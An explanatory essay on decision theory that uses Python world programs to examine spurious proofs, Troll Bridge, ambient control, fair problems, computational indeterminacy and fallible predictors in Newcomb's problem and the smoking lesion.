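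They saw a larger problem when the algorithm evaluates an agent other than itself. Suppose an agent can choose High, Med or Low, which are worth 3, 2 and 1, and its code always returns Low. The best action is High. But arithmetic proves that this agent never returns Med, so it also proves that if the agent returns Med, the outcome is worth 3, because a false statement implies anything. If the algorithm checks Med before High, it will report that Med is the best action. An agent that acts on the algorithm's answer is protected against such spurious proofs, but this agent ignores the answer.

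A definition of the best action that works only for agents that already follow it is of limited use for judging whether another agent chose well. One might object that a program that always returns Low isn't choosing anything, so it makes no sense to ask what it should have done. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), a longer version of the paper, Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a procedure has to be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would qualify, but they don't answer the question.

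Soares and Fallenstein also didn't know how to extend the method from proofs to expected utilities. The agent would have to work out the probability of each outcome given that agent() returns a, and for any action it doesn't return, that condition has probability zero. They asked which laws of logic would fail if a program returned something other than what it actually returns, and weren't sure that the question has an answer. *Understanding Trust*, the 2025 work on agents that might rewrite themselves, uses expected utilities anyway. Demski and colleagues explain that Löb's theorem had created serious obstacles for agents that must prove what their actions will achieve.

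### Misleading proofs that survive the repair

Nesov's rule prevents a system from proving that the agent won't take an action, but the agent can sometimes still prove a seemingly wrong statement about that action.

One hope was to recognise genuine consequences by the length of their proofs. A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post suggested ignoring an implication if the easiest way to prove it is to show that its premise is false. Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such test by choosing a proof system in which some proofs are longer than others. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, a later post, gives a short example against a similar idea of Garrabrant's. If the agent returns 1, world() returns 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. If the agent returns 2, world() returns 5. The agent returns 1 if arithmetic proves that doing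 so implies that world() returns 10, and otherwise returns 2.

Since arithmetic is presumably consistent, it would seem that world() would return 10 if the agent returned 1. Yet there is a short proof that it would return 0. Suppose the agent returns 1. Then arithmetic proves that if the agent returns 1, world() returns 10. Arithmetic can also prove that the agent returns 1, by checking the proof that the agent relied on. So arithmetic proves that world() returns 10, and therefore that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so arithmetic is inconsistent and world() returns 0. The post argues that we should trust our intuition here and not accept that world() would really return 0.

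*Troll Bridge*, a LessWrong post that presents results by Sam Eisenstat, uses this kind of argument against agents that follow Nesov's rule. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, an explosion is worth −10, and staying is worth 0. In one version, the agent assigns probabilities to its actions and takes any action to which it gives probability zero, which is Nesov's rule in another form. The troll counts crossing under this rule as crossing for a bad reason. Otherwise, the agent picks the action with the higher expected utility, and it stays if the two are equal.

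Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. Crossing then looks worse than staying, so the agent would cross only if it gave crossing a probability of zero. In that case, the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the statement "crossing leads to an explosion" has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement has a proof. The agent therefore becomes certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, and it stays.

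It would stay even if the explosion were worth −0.000001, because it treats that loss as certain. An agent that doubted its own logic might sensibly weigh a small chance of the loss against a gain of 10. Experience doesn't necessarily help either, since the post describes a learning agent that may cross safely many times, then discover the proof and never cross again.

A commenter thought the reasoning could be sane. In a version where the agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing is good, crossing would mean that it had proved its own consistency, so its logic would be inconsistent and the bridge would blow up. The post's author agreed that the argument isn't obviously pathological, but compared it to chess, where a player has to work out what a move leads to before calling it insane. If the player assumes that only a lunatic would make the move, and that the lunatic would then play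 badly, a good move will look terrible.

The post calls this a catch-22, because Nesov's rule leaves the agent open to the argument about the bridge, but dropping the rule leaves it open to spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. The post considers replacing the rule with a full account of what follows from an impossible choice, or accepting that some problems are too hard.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) suggests that people may have been wrong to look for a single correct procedure. The laws of probability require the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to 1, but they don't determine how likely rain is. Perhaps rationality similarly places only a few requirements on an agent's beliefs about what would follow from each action, and leaves the rest to the agent. The argument about the bridge then fails at the step from "the agent can prove that crossing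 leads to an explosion" to "the agent doesn't cross", because the agent's estimate of what would happen if it crossed no longer has to match what it can prove about crossing.

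## Which parts of a world program count as the agent?

So far the predictor has always run agent() itself, so a reader could find every place where the agent's decision matters by searching for that name. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, asked what happens when the predictor runs different code. He took Slepnev's four-line program for Newcomb's problem and changed the name in one of the two calls:

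```python
def world2():
    transparent = 1000
    opaque = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return opaque + (transparent if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

agent2() returns the same output as agent() but needn't resemble it in any other way. An agent that searches for its own name finds it only in the last line. If it considers different outputs for that call but treats the result of agent2() as fixed, taking both boxes looks $1,000 better whatever the opaque box contains, so it returns 2. But then agent2() also returns 2, the opaque box is empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that knows the two outputs match compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and returns 1.

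A causal decision theorist would do the same calculation on principle, but this agent may two-box only because it has misread the program. A commenter on Nesov's post saw nothing wrong with replacing the call to agent() with each action in turn and keeping the best one. A reader can solve the small programs by hand this way. Nesov referred him back to world2(), where replacing the visible call does not change the predictor.

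The mistake is even easier to make when the programmer marks the place where the decision goes:

```python
def world3(action):
    transparent = 1000
    opaque = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return opaque + (transparent if action == 2 else 0)
```

The parameter `action` takes the value that agent() returns. The problem is the same as in world2(), but `action` now looks like the only thing the agent controls. Nesov called this explicit dependence bias. His remedy was to define a new program that returns world3(agent()), ignore where world3 and agent were joined, and work out from the code alone what depends on the decision. Once we write out the code of world3, the new program is equivalent to world2().

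Even Slepnev's original program has no specially marked place for the agent. We could replace each call to agent() with the function's code, and the program would return the same number without containing the name. Nesov added in the comments that he could have used yet another program, agent3(), for the choice. An agent that knows its own code as agent() would then have to show that both agent2() and agent3() match it.

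Nesov calls this kind of influence *ambient control*. The agent affects the world "not from any given location, but potentially from anywhere", and part of deciding is finding out where. Its choice makes a statement such as "agent() == 1" true or false, and so determines whatever follows from that statement. If the agent can prove that agent2() matches it, its choice also determines the contents of the opaque box.

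He concluded that a problem statement should leave out the dependence. A payoff table needs a cell for every combination of act and state, including those that never occur, whereas a closed program describes only the actual world and how to compute its utility. The agent reconstructs the alternatives while it looks for consequences of its possible outputs.

### How much of the agent is in agent()?

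One reader of Nesov's post suggested renaming agent() to choice() or decision(), because the function seemed to contain only a rule for choosing, while the beliefs and preferences were all in world(). Nesov answered that world() is part of agent(), because the agent knows the world program it is working with. Each contains the other in a different sense, since the world program runs the agent's code and the agent's code includes a description of the world program. Another commenter added that outside toy examples, the agent's prior over possible worlds clearly belongs to the agent too.

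For a person, agent() covers much less than the whole mind. Most of your memories and tastes have no bearing on whether you take one box in Newcomb's problem, so someone might predict that choice even if they couldn't predict what you would draw on a whiteboard. Two people who would draw different pictures can also run the same short calculation in a prisoner's dilemma. A modeller who uses the same function name for both people is claiming only that this calculation matches. The claim may be false if one of them is still wavering between theories and draws on half-remembered arguments to decide.

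### Why no procedure can find every match

Since agent() and agent2() take no input, an outsider could compare them by running both, provided that both stop. The agent can't do this while it deliberates, because running agent() would start the same deliberation, which would run agent() again, and so on without end. The agent has to reason about the code instead.

No general procedure can do that reasoning for every pair of programs. To see why, let Q be any program at all, and suppose that stops_within(Q, n) runs Q for n steps and reports whether it has stopped by then. Consider these two functions:

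```python
def f(n):
    return 1 if stops_within(Q, n) else 0

def g(n):
    return 0
```

Both f and g always finish. If Q never stops, f returns 0 for every n, so f and g compute the same function. If Q stops after 5,000 steps, they agree for every n below 5,000 and differ from there on. A procedure that could tell whether any two programs compute the same function could therefore tell whether any program Q ever stops, which Turing proved impossible. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a more general theorem, that no procedure can decide whether the function a program computes has a given property, unless all such functions have it or none do.

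Agents can still recognise particular matches. It is easy to prove that the loop and the formula for adding up whole numbers always agree, and even easier to prove that a predictor matches the agent if it is a copy of the agent's code with the variables renamed. But failing to find a link doesn't show that a program is unrelated to the agent. So the agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory* can't safely ignore a program just because the program's text never calls the agent.

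Soares and Fallenstein met the same obstacle when they considered drawing decision problems as graphs, with a single node for the agent's algorithm and arrows to everything that depends on it. Drawing such a graph requires separating the algorithm from the physical processes that carry it out, and recognising it even when it is written in a different programming language or someone has deliberately obscured it. Their proof-searching agent avoids the graph, but only because it relies on proofs to identify the algorithm.

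### Should the world receive the policy as an argument?

One could try to avoid the search by forbidding hidden copies. In a LessWrong discussion that returned to Nesov's world3, one participant proposed that the world program should take the agent's complete policy as its argument:

```python
def world(policy):
    prediction = policy()
    choice = policy()
    large = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
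    small = 1000 if choice == 2 else 0
    return large + small
```

A decision theory is then a separate procedure that reads the world program's source code and produces a policy. The world program can run that policy any number of times, for both real and predicted decisions, but it may not refer to the agent's choices in any other way. The participant had found that this format made the theory easier to build on and underspecified problems easier to notice. It also separates the question, the answer, and the method of finding the answer, which are mixed together in a program that contains the agent's decision theory.

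The other side kept the world program closed, meaning that it takes no argument. They argued that an agent lives in the world it is trying to affect, so a faithful program must contain the agent's decision procedure as a subroutine. They also asked how anyone could enforce the ban on other references. Someone could copy the agent's code, rename every symbol, scramble the result, and run it on an emulated Linux machine inside a browser on a simulated Windows computer. All of this could be a small part of a world program that also simulates a planet and billions of people. The outcome would then depend on the agent's decision, but nobody could find that dependence by inspecting the program.

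The defender of the argument format replied that this isn't allowed. Writing a world program is like issuing a challenge to which the policy is the response, so the challenger has no policy to copy yet. A modeller who wants copies has to include the rule that makes them, or the agents will be unrelated. The other side answered that a copier can use the agent's code, which already exists, without knowing what policy it will produce. They added that the rules we adopt for puzzles don't determine what happens in the real world.

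The defender called the difference a refactoring, meaning a rearrangement of code that leaves the results unchanged, since results in one format carry over to the other. That is true once someone has found every way the program depends on the agent and made it go through the argument. Nesov objected that updateless decision theory is supposed to find those dependences, so a format that takes them as given assumes the problem is already solved. His world3 has a parameter but also depends on the agent in a way that bypasses it. Knowing that a correct way to divide up the program exists doesn't help an agent much if the agent has no way to find it.

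The argument format is better for someone inventing a puzzle, because the inventor knows where the copies are and can list the value of every policy. It is also the natural format for software that people can build today. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses it for Newcomb's problem. Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards, usually on the assumption that the environment responds only to the agent's actions. The paper's infra-Bayesian agent instead passes the environment both its policy and an action drawn from that policy. It judges each policy by its worst expected result over a set of hypotheses.

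In their version, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. The predictor reads the policy directly and, if perfect, predicts one-boxing at the same rate p at which the agent one-boxes. The average reward is then 10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p, which is highest when the agent always takes one box. The agent finds this policy, but Aryal and colleagues had given it the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, and they note that it has nothing to learn in this environment. The experiment shows that an agent can choose well once it knows how the prediction depends on its policy, but doesn't test whether an agent could discover that dependence.

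### Paying for the code instead of the behaviour

The two formats also differ over which stories count as decision problems. A computer stores source code as a string of digits, which one can read as a single very large number. Suppose the agent receives a dollar if and only if its source code, read this way, is a prime number:

```python
def world():
    return 1 if is_prime(code_number(agent)) else 0
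```

A world program can pay the agent a dollar based on its source code without ever running it. Two agents with identical policies can then receive different amounts, and adding a comment to the code could win or lose the dollar without changing what the agent does. The defender of the argument format called this a stupid problem and didn't regard it as a decision problem. The problem can't be written if world() receives only a table of actions. Nesov accepted it as a decision problem, since an agent that considers it will correctly conclude that its action makes no difference.

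Decision theorists who want to compare theories by their winnings need to exclude problems that reward agents for using a particular theory, because anyone can invent one that favours the theory they prefer. One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), a LessWrong post, imagined Alphabetic Decision Theory, which picks the option whose description comes first alphabetically. It does better than any other theory if Omega gives $1,000 to its followers and tortures everyone else for a year. A *fair* problem rewards an agent only for what it does and what others predict it will do. Newcomb's problem is fair because any agent that would take one box gets the million, whatever its reasons.

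A problem can be fair even if no agent can reliably win the full prize. In one example, Omega simulates the agent choosing between two boxes, then puts $100 in the box that the simulated agent doesn't choose. An agent that doesn't randomise always gets nothing, while one that tosses a fresh coin at each call gets $50 on average. No agent can average more than that, but the problem is fair because Omega treats every agent alike.

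### A predictor that runs someone else's theory

Yudkowsky's Timeless Decision Theory (TDT) has an agent choose as if it were setting the output of its own computation wherever that computation occurs. *Problematic Problems for TDT* tests the definition of fairness with a small change to Newcomb's problem. Omega announces that it has simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem and filled the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box. Omega makes no prediction about the agent in front of it.

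```python
def world():
    prediction = tdt_agent()
    choice = agent()
    large = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    small = 1000 if choice == 2 else 0
    return large + small
```

| Who is choosing | agent() returns | tdt_agent() returns | world() returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The TDT agent | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| The TDT agent | 2 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Any unconnected agent | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
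| Any unconnected agent | 2 | 1 | 1,001,000 |

The TDT agent sees that its choice matches the simulation, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. An EDT agent can do the same, after working out that the simulated agent must have taken one box. The difference in winnings grows if the transparent box holds more, and the CDT agent can approach twice the TDT agent's winnings.

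In a second case, Omega offers ten boxes and lets the agent take one. It has simulated a TDT agent many times and put $1 million in the box that this agent was least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there was a tie. The least likely box can't have a probability above 1/10, so the TDT agent does best by picking each box with equal probability. The money then goes into box 1, and the TDT agent finds it 10% of the time. Any other agent can follow this reasoning, take box 1 and be certain to win. With a hundred boxes, the TDT agent's chance would fall to 1%.

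The post counts these problems as fair because the payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes. One commenter saw hidden discrimination, because the opaque box's contents depend on the agent's choice only if it is a TDT agent. For any other agent, Omega has already filled the box. Another commenter added that every agent except the TDT agent knows that Omega didn't simulate it, and that the TDT agent lacks this information because of what it is, not because of any decision it makes.

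The two formats for world programs explain why the case is hard to classify. Suppose we rewrite it as world(policy), with tdt_agent() still on the first line. To be properly formed, the program must let only the argument carry the agent's choices. It meets this requirement for a CDT agent but not for a TDT agent. In the TDT case it breaks the rule as world3 does, and trying out policies in the argument would wrongly credit two-boxing with $1,001,000.

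A TDT agent might try to escape by differing slightly from the agent that Omega simulated. One commenter introduced Alice and Bob, TDT programs whose code is identical except for a comment in the code that gives each its name. Omega reveals that it simulated Alice, so Alice must take one box. According to the commenter, Bob can see that he isn't the simulated program, work out that Alice takes one box, and take both. Yet when Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma, they are supposed to treat each other as twins and cooperate.

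Another reader objected that this is contradictory because Bob reads the same code both times but treats it as his own only when it suits him. The reply was that the code's input differs between the two problems. In the dilemma, Alice examines Bob while Bob examines Alice, so each processes the description "identical to me except for a comment". In Omega's problem, the simulated Alice examines an exact copy of herself, while Bob examines a program with a different name. A function can return different answers for different inputs, so Bob should ask whether his output for his input is linked to Alice's output for hers.

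This solves Bob's problem, but the post's author pointed out two remaining difficulties. If small differences are enough to separate programs, TDT agents may cooperate only with exact clones. And someone can always write a version of the problem in which Omega simulates Bob, so that Bob has to leave the extra money behind instead. Every theory has a problem of this kind on which its followers do worse than others, so no theory can do best on every problem that is fair by the original definition. The author was open to a narrower definition but had none to propose.

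A narrower definition would also have to handle an Omega that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent. The simulated CDT agent takes both boxes and the simulated TDT agent takes one, so the opaque box is full half the time. A real TDT agent therefore averages $500,000 and a real CDT agent averages $501,000. The TDT agent can't gain by taking both boxes, because its simulation would do the same, so the opaque box would always be empty and both agents would get $1,000.

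One commenter denied that CDT wins here. If CDT agents also took one box, the opaque box would always be full and everyone would get $1,000,000. The CDT agent's mistake costs both agents about half a million dollars, though it costs the CDT agent $1,000 less. This seems right as a judgement of the two theories, but it means we can't compare them just by seeing who leaves with more money. We have to ask what each agent could have obtained, which requires already knowing which computations in the program its choice affects.

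### Do physical facts settle which algorithm is running?

Whether agent2() returns the same output as agent() is a mathematical question with a definite answer, even when nobody can find it. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that the corresponding question about physical systems has no definite answer. Functional decision theory requires one because it relies on what Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call subjunctive dependence, in which implementations of the same mathematical function must give the same result for logical rather than causal reasons.

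MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign land that works identically, except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If you enter 2 + 2, it displays −4. Perhaps the minus sign means the same thing there as here, and the machine computes the sum and then reverses its sign. Or perhaps people there write positive numbers with a dash and negative ones without, in which case it runs the same algorithm as ours. Both readings fit everything the machine does. MacAskill concludes that there are only two physical processes, and that it is up to us whether we call their algorithms the same.

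If so, it is also up to us whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm. FDT would recommend taking one box or two depending on how we read the predictor's symbols, and MacAskill finds the choice between readings fundamentally arbitrary.

One reply is that the calculators are linked on either reading. If our machine showed 5 for 2 + 2, the foreign one would show −5. A world program can include such a link without calling the two computations the same:

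```python
def flipped():
    return 3 - agent()
```

This function returns 2 when the agent returns 1, and 1 when the agent returns 2. A predictor could run flipped() and fill the opaque box when it returns 2. One-boxing would still lead to the million, and an agent that reasons about the whole program would find this out without deciding whether flipped() counts as the agent. Like the labels on the agent's actions, the dash on the calculator doesn't matter as long as the program specifies what happens after each output.

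MacAskill expected this kind of answer. He thinks the same trouble affects any account of how one physical process depends on the output of an algorithm that another process runs. Most accounts of physical computation look for a mapping from a system's physical states to the states of a computation, and a complicated system allows many mappings. Some part of the US economy might match the agent's algorithm under one of them. When the agent supposed that its algorithm returned something else, it would then have to suppose that the economy was different as well as the prediction, and count gains and losses that have nothing to do with the boxes.

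In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir accept that it is often indeterminate what function a system computes, but argue that people have conflated two distinct kinds of indeterminacy. One concerns how we group a system's physical states and match them to abstract ones. The economy example depends on that choice. The calculators seem to raise a different problem, because we can agree on which displays to tell apart and still disagree about what the dash means. The function flipped() deals with the dash but doesn't help with the economy.

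A commenter on MacAskill's post agreed that a satisfactory theory mustn't imply that every algorithm is running everywhere, and called this one of the main obstacles to such a theory. But he thought that we need facts about computation for reasons besides FDT. Many people believe that whether an organism suffers depends on what its brain computes, and this view requires a fact about what the brain computes. Someone who rejects such facts has to give up that view of the mind as well as FDT. He also compared judgements about logical dependence to a Bayesian's prior, which physical facts don't determine either, but which we still use to make decisions. He admitted that less indeterminacy would be better.

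In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why an FDT agent should suppose that a mathematical function has a different output, when it could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This supposition could be true, since some possible agents do choose A, and it doesn't require us to trace a single algorithm through the physical world. It seems to be enough in Newcomb's problem, because a good predictor who examined a different kind of agent would have made a different forecast. In the twin dilemma, though, if I suppose that I am a cooperator, I can infer what my twin will do only by also supposing that my twin is the same kind of agent, and we still need a criterion for when two agents are the same kind.

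## How can a fallible predictor be written into the program?

Nearly all the predictors so far have been perfect, because the world program called the agent function and used its answer unchanged. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, though, the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. Its *accuracy*, R, is the probability that its prediction is right, and has to be the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. A programmer also has to decide what produces the errors, and there are at least five ways to do it:

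| Encoding | How the predictor works | Where its errors come from |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped answer | Calls the agent, then sometimes reverses the answer | A random draw by the predictor |
| Coin toss | Sometimes calls the agent, otherwise tosses a coin | The coin |
| Noisy agent | Calls the agent and uses the answer | Random draws inside the agent |
| Separate program | Runs different code that probably agrees with the agent | Differences between the two programs |
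| Statistics | Looks up what similar people did | Differences between the agent and those people |

An outside observer could measure the same R in all five cases, but the best choice is not the same in all of them.

### Errors that the predictor adds

The simplest encoding calls the agent and reverses the answer with probability 1 − R. In Python, `random()` returns a random number between 0 and 1, and `3 - prediction` swaps 1 and 2.

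```python
from random import random

def world():
    prediction = agent()
    if random() > R:
        prediction = 3 - prediction
    choice = agent()
    large = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    small = 1000 if choice == 2 else 0
    return large + small
```

Alternatively, the predictor can call the agent with probability 2R − 1 and otherwise toss a fair coin. The lines that set `prediction` then become:

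```python
    if random() < 2 * R - 1:
        prediction = agent()
    else:
        prediction = 1 if random() < 0.5 else 2
```

Cooper and colleagues use this model for a predictor with 75% accuracy. The predictor runs the agent in half of all cases and is always right in those. In the other cases it tosses the coin and is right half the time, so it is right in ½ + ¼ = ¾ of all cases.

With either encoding, an agent that always takes one box finds the million with probability 0.75, so its policy is worth $750,000. An agent that always takes both boxes finds the million with probability 0.25 and always gets the $1,000, so its policy is worth $251,000.

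The two encodings also agree if the agent randomises. Suppose it takes one box with probability p, making a fresh draw at each call. The predictor that flips answers expects one-boxing with probability pR + (1 − p)(1 − R). The predictor that tosses coins expects it with probability (2R − 1)p + (1 − R), which is the same expression rearranged. (Cooper and colleagues call a rule of this kind a dependence function, and they also study rules that don't give a straight line.)

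The equality holds only if the agent can't see the predictor's random draw. Suppose R is 0.75 and every call to the agent receives the result of that draw as input. If the predictor will flip the answer, the agent should take both boxes, because the predictor will turn "two" into "one" and fill the opaque box. The best policy then averages $1,000,250. If the program has the predictor toss a coin instead of flipping the answer, taking both boxes on those draws gains only the usual $1,000, and the best policy averages $750,500. The two programs also differ in how many times they call the agent, which matters to an agent that is unsure whether it is making the real choice or supplying the prediction.

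### How accurate must the predictor be?

The values for a general R give the accuracy at which one-boxing starts to win:

value of one-boxing = R × 1,000,000

value of two-boxing = (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

One-boxing is worth more if (2R − 1) × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000, that is, if R is above 0.5005, the figure that Gardner's readers found.

Counterfactual mugging works the same way. A fallible Omega will sometimes fail to reward an agent that would have paid, and will sometimes reward one that would have refused. Leaving out the agent's starting balance, the values are:

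value of paying = ½ × (−100) + ½ × R × 10,000 = 5,000R − 50

value of refusing = ½ × (1 − R) × 10,000 = 5,000 − 5,000R

Paying is worth more than refusing if 10,000R > 5,050, which means R > 0.505. At R = 0.75, paying is worth $3,700 and refusing is worth $1,250.

Both thresholds come from one formula. If the cooperative act costs c whatever the prediction, and a favourable prediction brings a prize L, the act is worthwhile when

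R > ½ + c / (2L)

The formula also covers the twin prisoner's dilemma if R is the probability that the twin makes the same move. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 2 whatever the twin does, and the twin's cooperation raises it by 3.

| Problem | Cost (c) | Prize (L) | R must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.5005 |
| Counterfactual mugging | $100 | $10,000 | 0.505 |
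| Twin dilemma | 2 | 3 | 0.833 |

These thresholds apply to an agent that compares whole policies. A CDT agent takes both boxes at any R, and an agent that rules out tails once it has seen heads refuses to pay the mugger at any R.

A predictor only slightly more accurate than a coin flip is therefore enough to create a conflict in Newcomb's problem, although many people think the puzzle needs a much more accurate one. Neal quotes Nozick's guess that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal doubts this, and notes that philosophers often set the accuracy at 90%. They also defend one-boxing on the grounds that it has a higher average return, but that argument would work just as well at 51%.

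### Errors that come from the agent

A programmer can leave the predictor alone and put the randomness in the agent. Suppose the agent intends to take one box, but at each call it has a 10% chance of doing the opposite:

```python
def agent():
    intended = 1
    return intended if random() < 0.9 else 3 - intended
```

World() calls this function twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. Each call makes its own draw, so there are four possible results:

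| Prediction | Choice | Probability | world() returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.09 | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

The prediction matches the choice in 82% of runs. But if the agent estimates each action's value from only the runs in which it takes that action, two-boxing will seem $1,000 better. The opaque box is full 90% of the time whether the agent takes one box or takes both by accident, because an accident at the second call is independent of what happened at the first. One-boxing therefore averages $900,000 and two-boxing averages $901,000.

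Comparing intentions gives the opposite result. An agent that intends to take one box averages $900,100. Changing `intended` to 2 changes it at both calls and lowers the average to $100,900.

This is why Slepnev doubted that randomness could block spurious proofs. The result depends on how many independent copies of the random variable the world contains. If there is only one, the program makes a single draw and passes it to both calls:

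```python
    draw = random()
    prediction = agent(draw)
    choice = agent(draw)
```

Now any random draw that changes the agent's choice also changes the prediction to match. Every run in which the agent takes one box returns $1,000,000, and every run in which it takes both returns $1,000, so judging actions by their average results gives the right answer. But the predictor is perfect again, because the same draws can't both cause its mistakes and make the agent's rare actions a reliable guide to the prediction.

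People can make random draws that a predictor shares, and draws that are separate from the predictor's. Neal suggests deciding by whether the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. You probably don't know the answer until you add them up, so it feels random, but a predictor that has your number can do the same sum and share the draw. A coin you toss after the predictor has filled the boxes gives you a separate draw.

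In another of Neal's examples, participants choose by a private random draw. Half take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart, but can't foresee individual draws, expects everyone in the first group to take one box and everyone in the second to take two. It is right 80% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two. But if you have decided to take one box with probability 0.8, you can infer that the opaque box is full. You can then be certain that the prediction is right if the draw leads you to take one box, and wrong if it leads you to take two. Neal therefore suggests a weaker condition for agents that randomise, that only their overall confidence in the prediction must be R.

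### A different program that probably agrees

In Dai's program for counterfactual mugging, a separate function, Omega_Predict, makes the forecast. According to *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent must judge this function's accuracy, and should pay if choosing to pay makes a forecast of "pay" more likely "by a sufficiently large margin".

The payoffs determine how strongly Omega's prediction must depend on the agent's action for paying to be the better choice. Let a be the probability that Omega predicts payment, supposing that the agent's function returns "pay", and let b be the same probability supposing that it returns "refuse". Paying raises the expected reward by ½ × 10,000 × (a − b) and has an expected cost of ½ × 100, so a − b must be more than 0.01. In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding difference must be more than 0.001. If the predictor is equally accurate for both actions,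 a is R and b is 1 − R, which gives the same thresholds for R as before.

R has a different meaning if neither program randomises. The forecast then matches the agent's output on every run or on none, so an R of 0.75 describes the agent's uncertainty about whether they match, which is a mathematical fact. This R may change as the agent learns more about the predictor's code.

The predictor's function can also match the agent on only some inputs. Suppose it matches on half of them, and its output on the rest doesn't depend on the agent. If the agent can't tell which kind of input it has, the margin is 0.5, the same as for the coin-tossing predictor with R = 0.75. If the agent can tell, it should take one box on the inputs where the function matches it and both boxes on the others.

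The margin depends on what would happen if the output were different, so the predictor's track record alone doesn't determine it. This is easiest to see when the predictor never examines the agent's reasoning.

### Prediction from statistics

MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that a predictor could succeed by knowing only where people come from, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. To put numbers on this, suppose that half of all participants are Scottish and half are English, and that 75% of the Scots and 25% of the English take one box. The predictor fills the opaque box for every Scot and leaves it empty for everyone else:

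```python
def world(nationality):
    prediction = 1 if nationality == "Scottish" else 2
    choice = agent()
    large = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    small = 1000 if choice == 2 else 0
    return large + small
```

| | One-boxers get | Two-boxers get |
|---|---|---|
| Scots | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| English | $0 | $1,000 |
| Average over all participants | $750,000 | $251,000 |

The predictor is right about 75% of one-boxers and 75% of two-boxers, and the averages in the bottom row match those for the flipped answer and the coin toss. But as with the predictor that reads DNA, the program calls the agent only for the choice, so changing the policy doesn't change the prediction, and two-boxing yields $1,000 more for both nationalities. If we weight the nationalities equally, a policy of one-boxing is worth $500,000 and a policy of two-boxing $501,000.

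An EDT agent that knows its nationality also takes both boxes, because its choice gives it no further evidence about the prediction. EDT and CDT give conflicting advice only if the agent doesn't know its nationality. Neal uses this to criticise a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about an oracle who asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant's classmates all favour taking both boxes. She takes both, finds the opaque box empty, and looks foolish. According to Neal, she could have worked out that the box was empty before choosing, so she never faced Newcomb's problem.

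Neal designs a predictor that avoids this flaw by using categories that participants can't place themselves in, such as ranges of brain volume or the presence of certain gene variants. The predictor needs the frequency of each category and the share of its members who take one box. Predicting the majority choice in each category is usually more accurate for one-boxers than for two-boxers, or the reverse. In one example, 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. Predicting the majority choice is right for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If the predictor instead predicts one-boxing for a random 13.9% of the first category and for everyone in the second, it is right for 77% of both groups.

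Neal's predictor has to deceive people to collect the data. It tells a sample of participants that they face a real Newcomb problem with a certain R, perhaps bribing others to testify to its past success, and records what they do. If the results don't allow that accuracy, it tries again with a lower R until it can achieve the accuracy it claims.

A 1992 experiment by Shafir and Tversky suggests that this could work. They told 40 people, who had just played a series of prisoner's dilemmas, that a computer program had predicted their next choice from their earlier ones, though no such program existed. Of the 40, 65% took one box. Neal reports that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers, though he thinks these figures are too high because the rule was fitted to the same 40 people.

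Private knowledge is a bigger obstacle. If you have an unusual trait, the statistics for your category mostly describe people who lack it. In one of Neal's examples, R is 0.7 and participants know whether they have a trait that 20% of people share. Given the prior beliefs he assumes, those with the trait should expect the prediction to be right only 56% of the time, and those without it about 73% of the time. Under EDT, both groups should still take one box. Neal advises everyone to take both boxes, as he does for any predictor that relies on statistics and doesn't simulate people's thoughts.

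### The smoking lesion

A medical story, the smoking lesion problem, has the same structure as prediction from statistics. In Neal's account, which follows the philosopher Arif Ahmed, Susan believes that smoking and lung cancer go together only because a lesion tends to cause both. She would enjoy smoking, and it wouldn't affect her health. Almost everyone agrees that she should smoke. With payoffs chosen to resemble Newcomb's problem, the program is:

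```python
def world(lesion):
    health = -1000000 if lesion else 0
    pleasure = 1000 if agent() == "smoke" else 0
    return health + pleasure
```

Smoking adds 1,000 whether or not Susan has the lesion. *Functional Decision Theory* recommends smoking here and taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and counts it as an advantage that the theory can do both.

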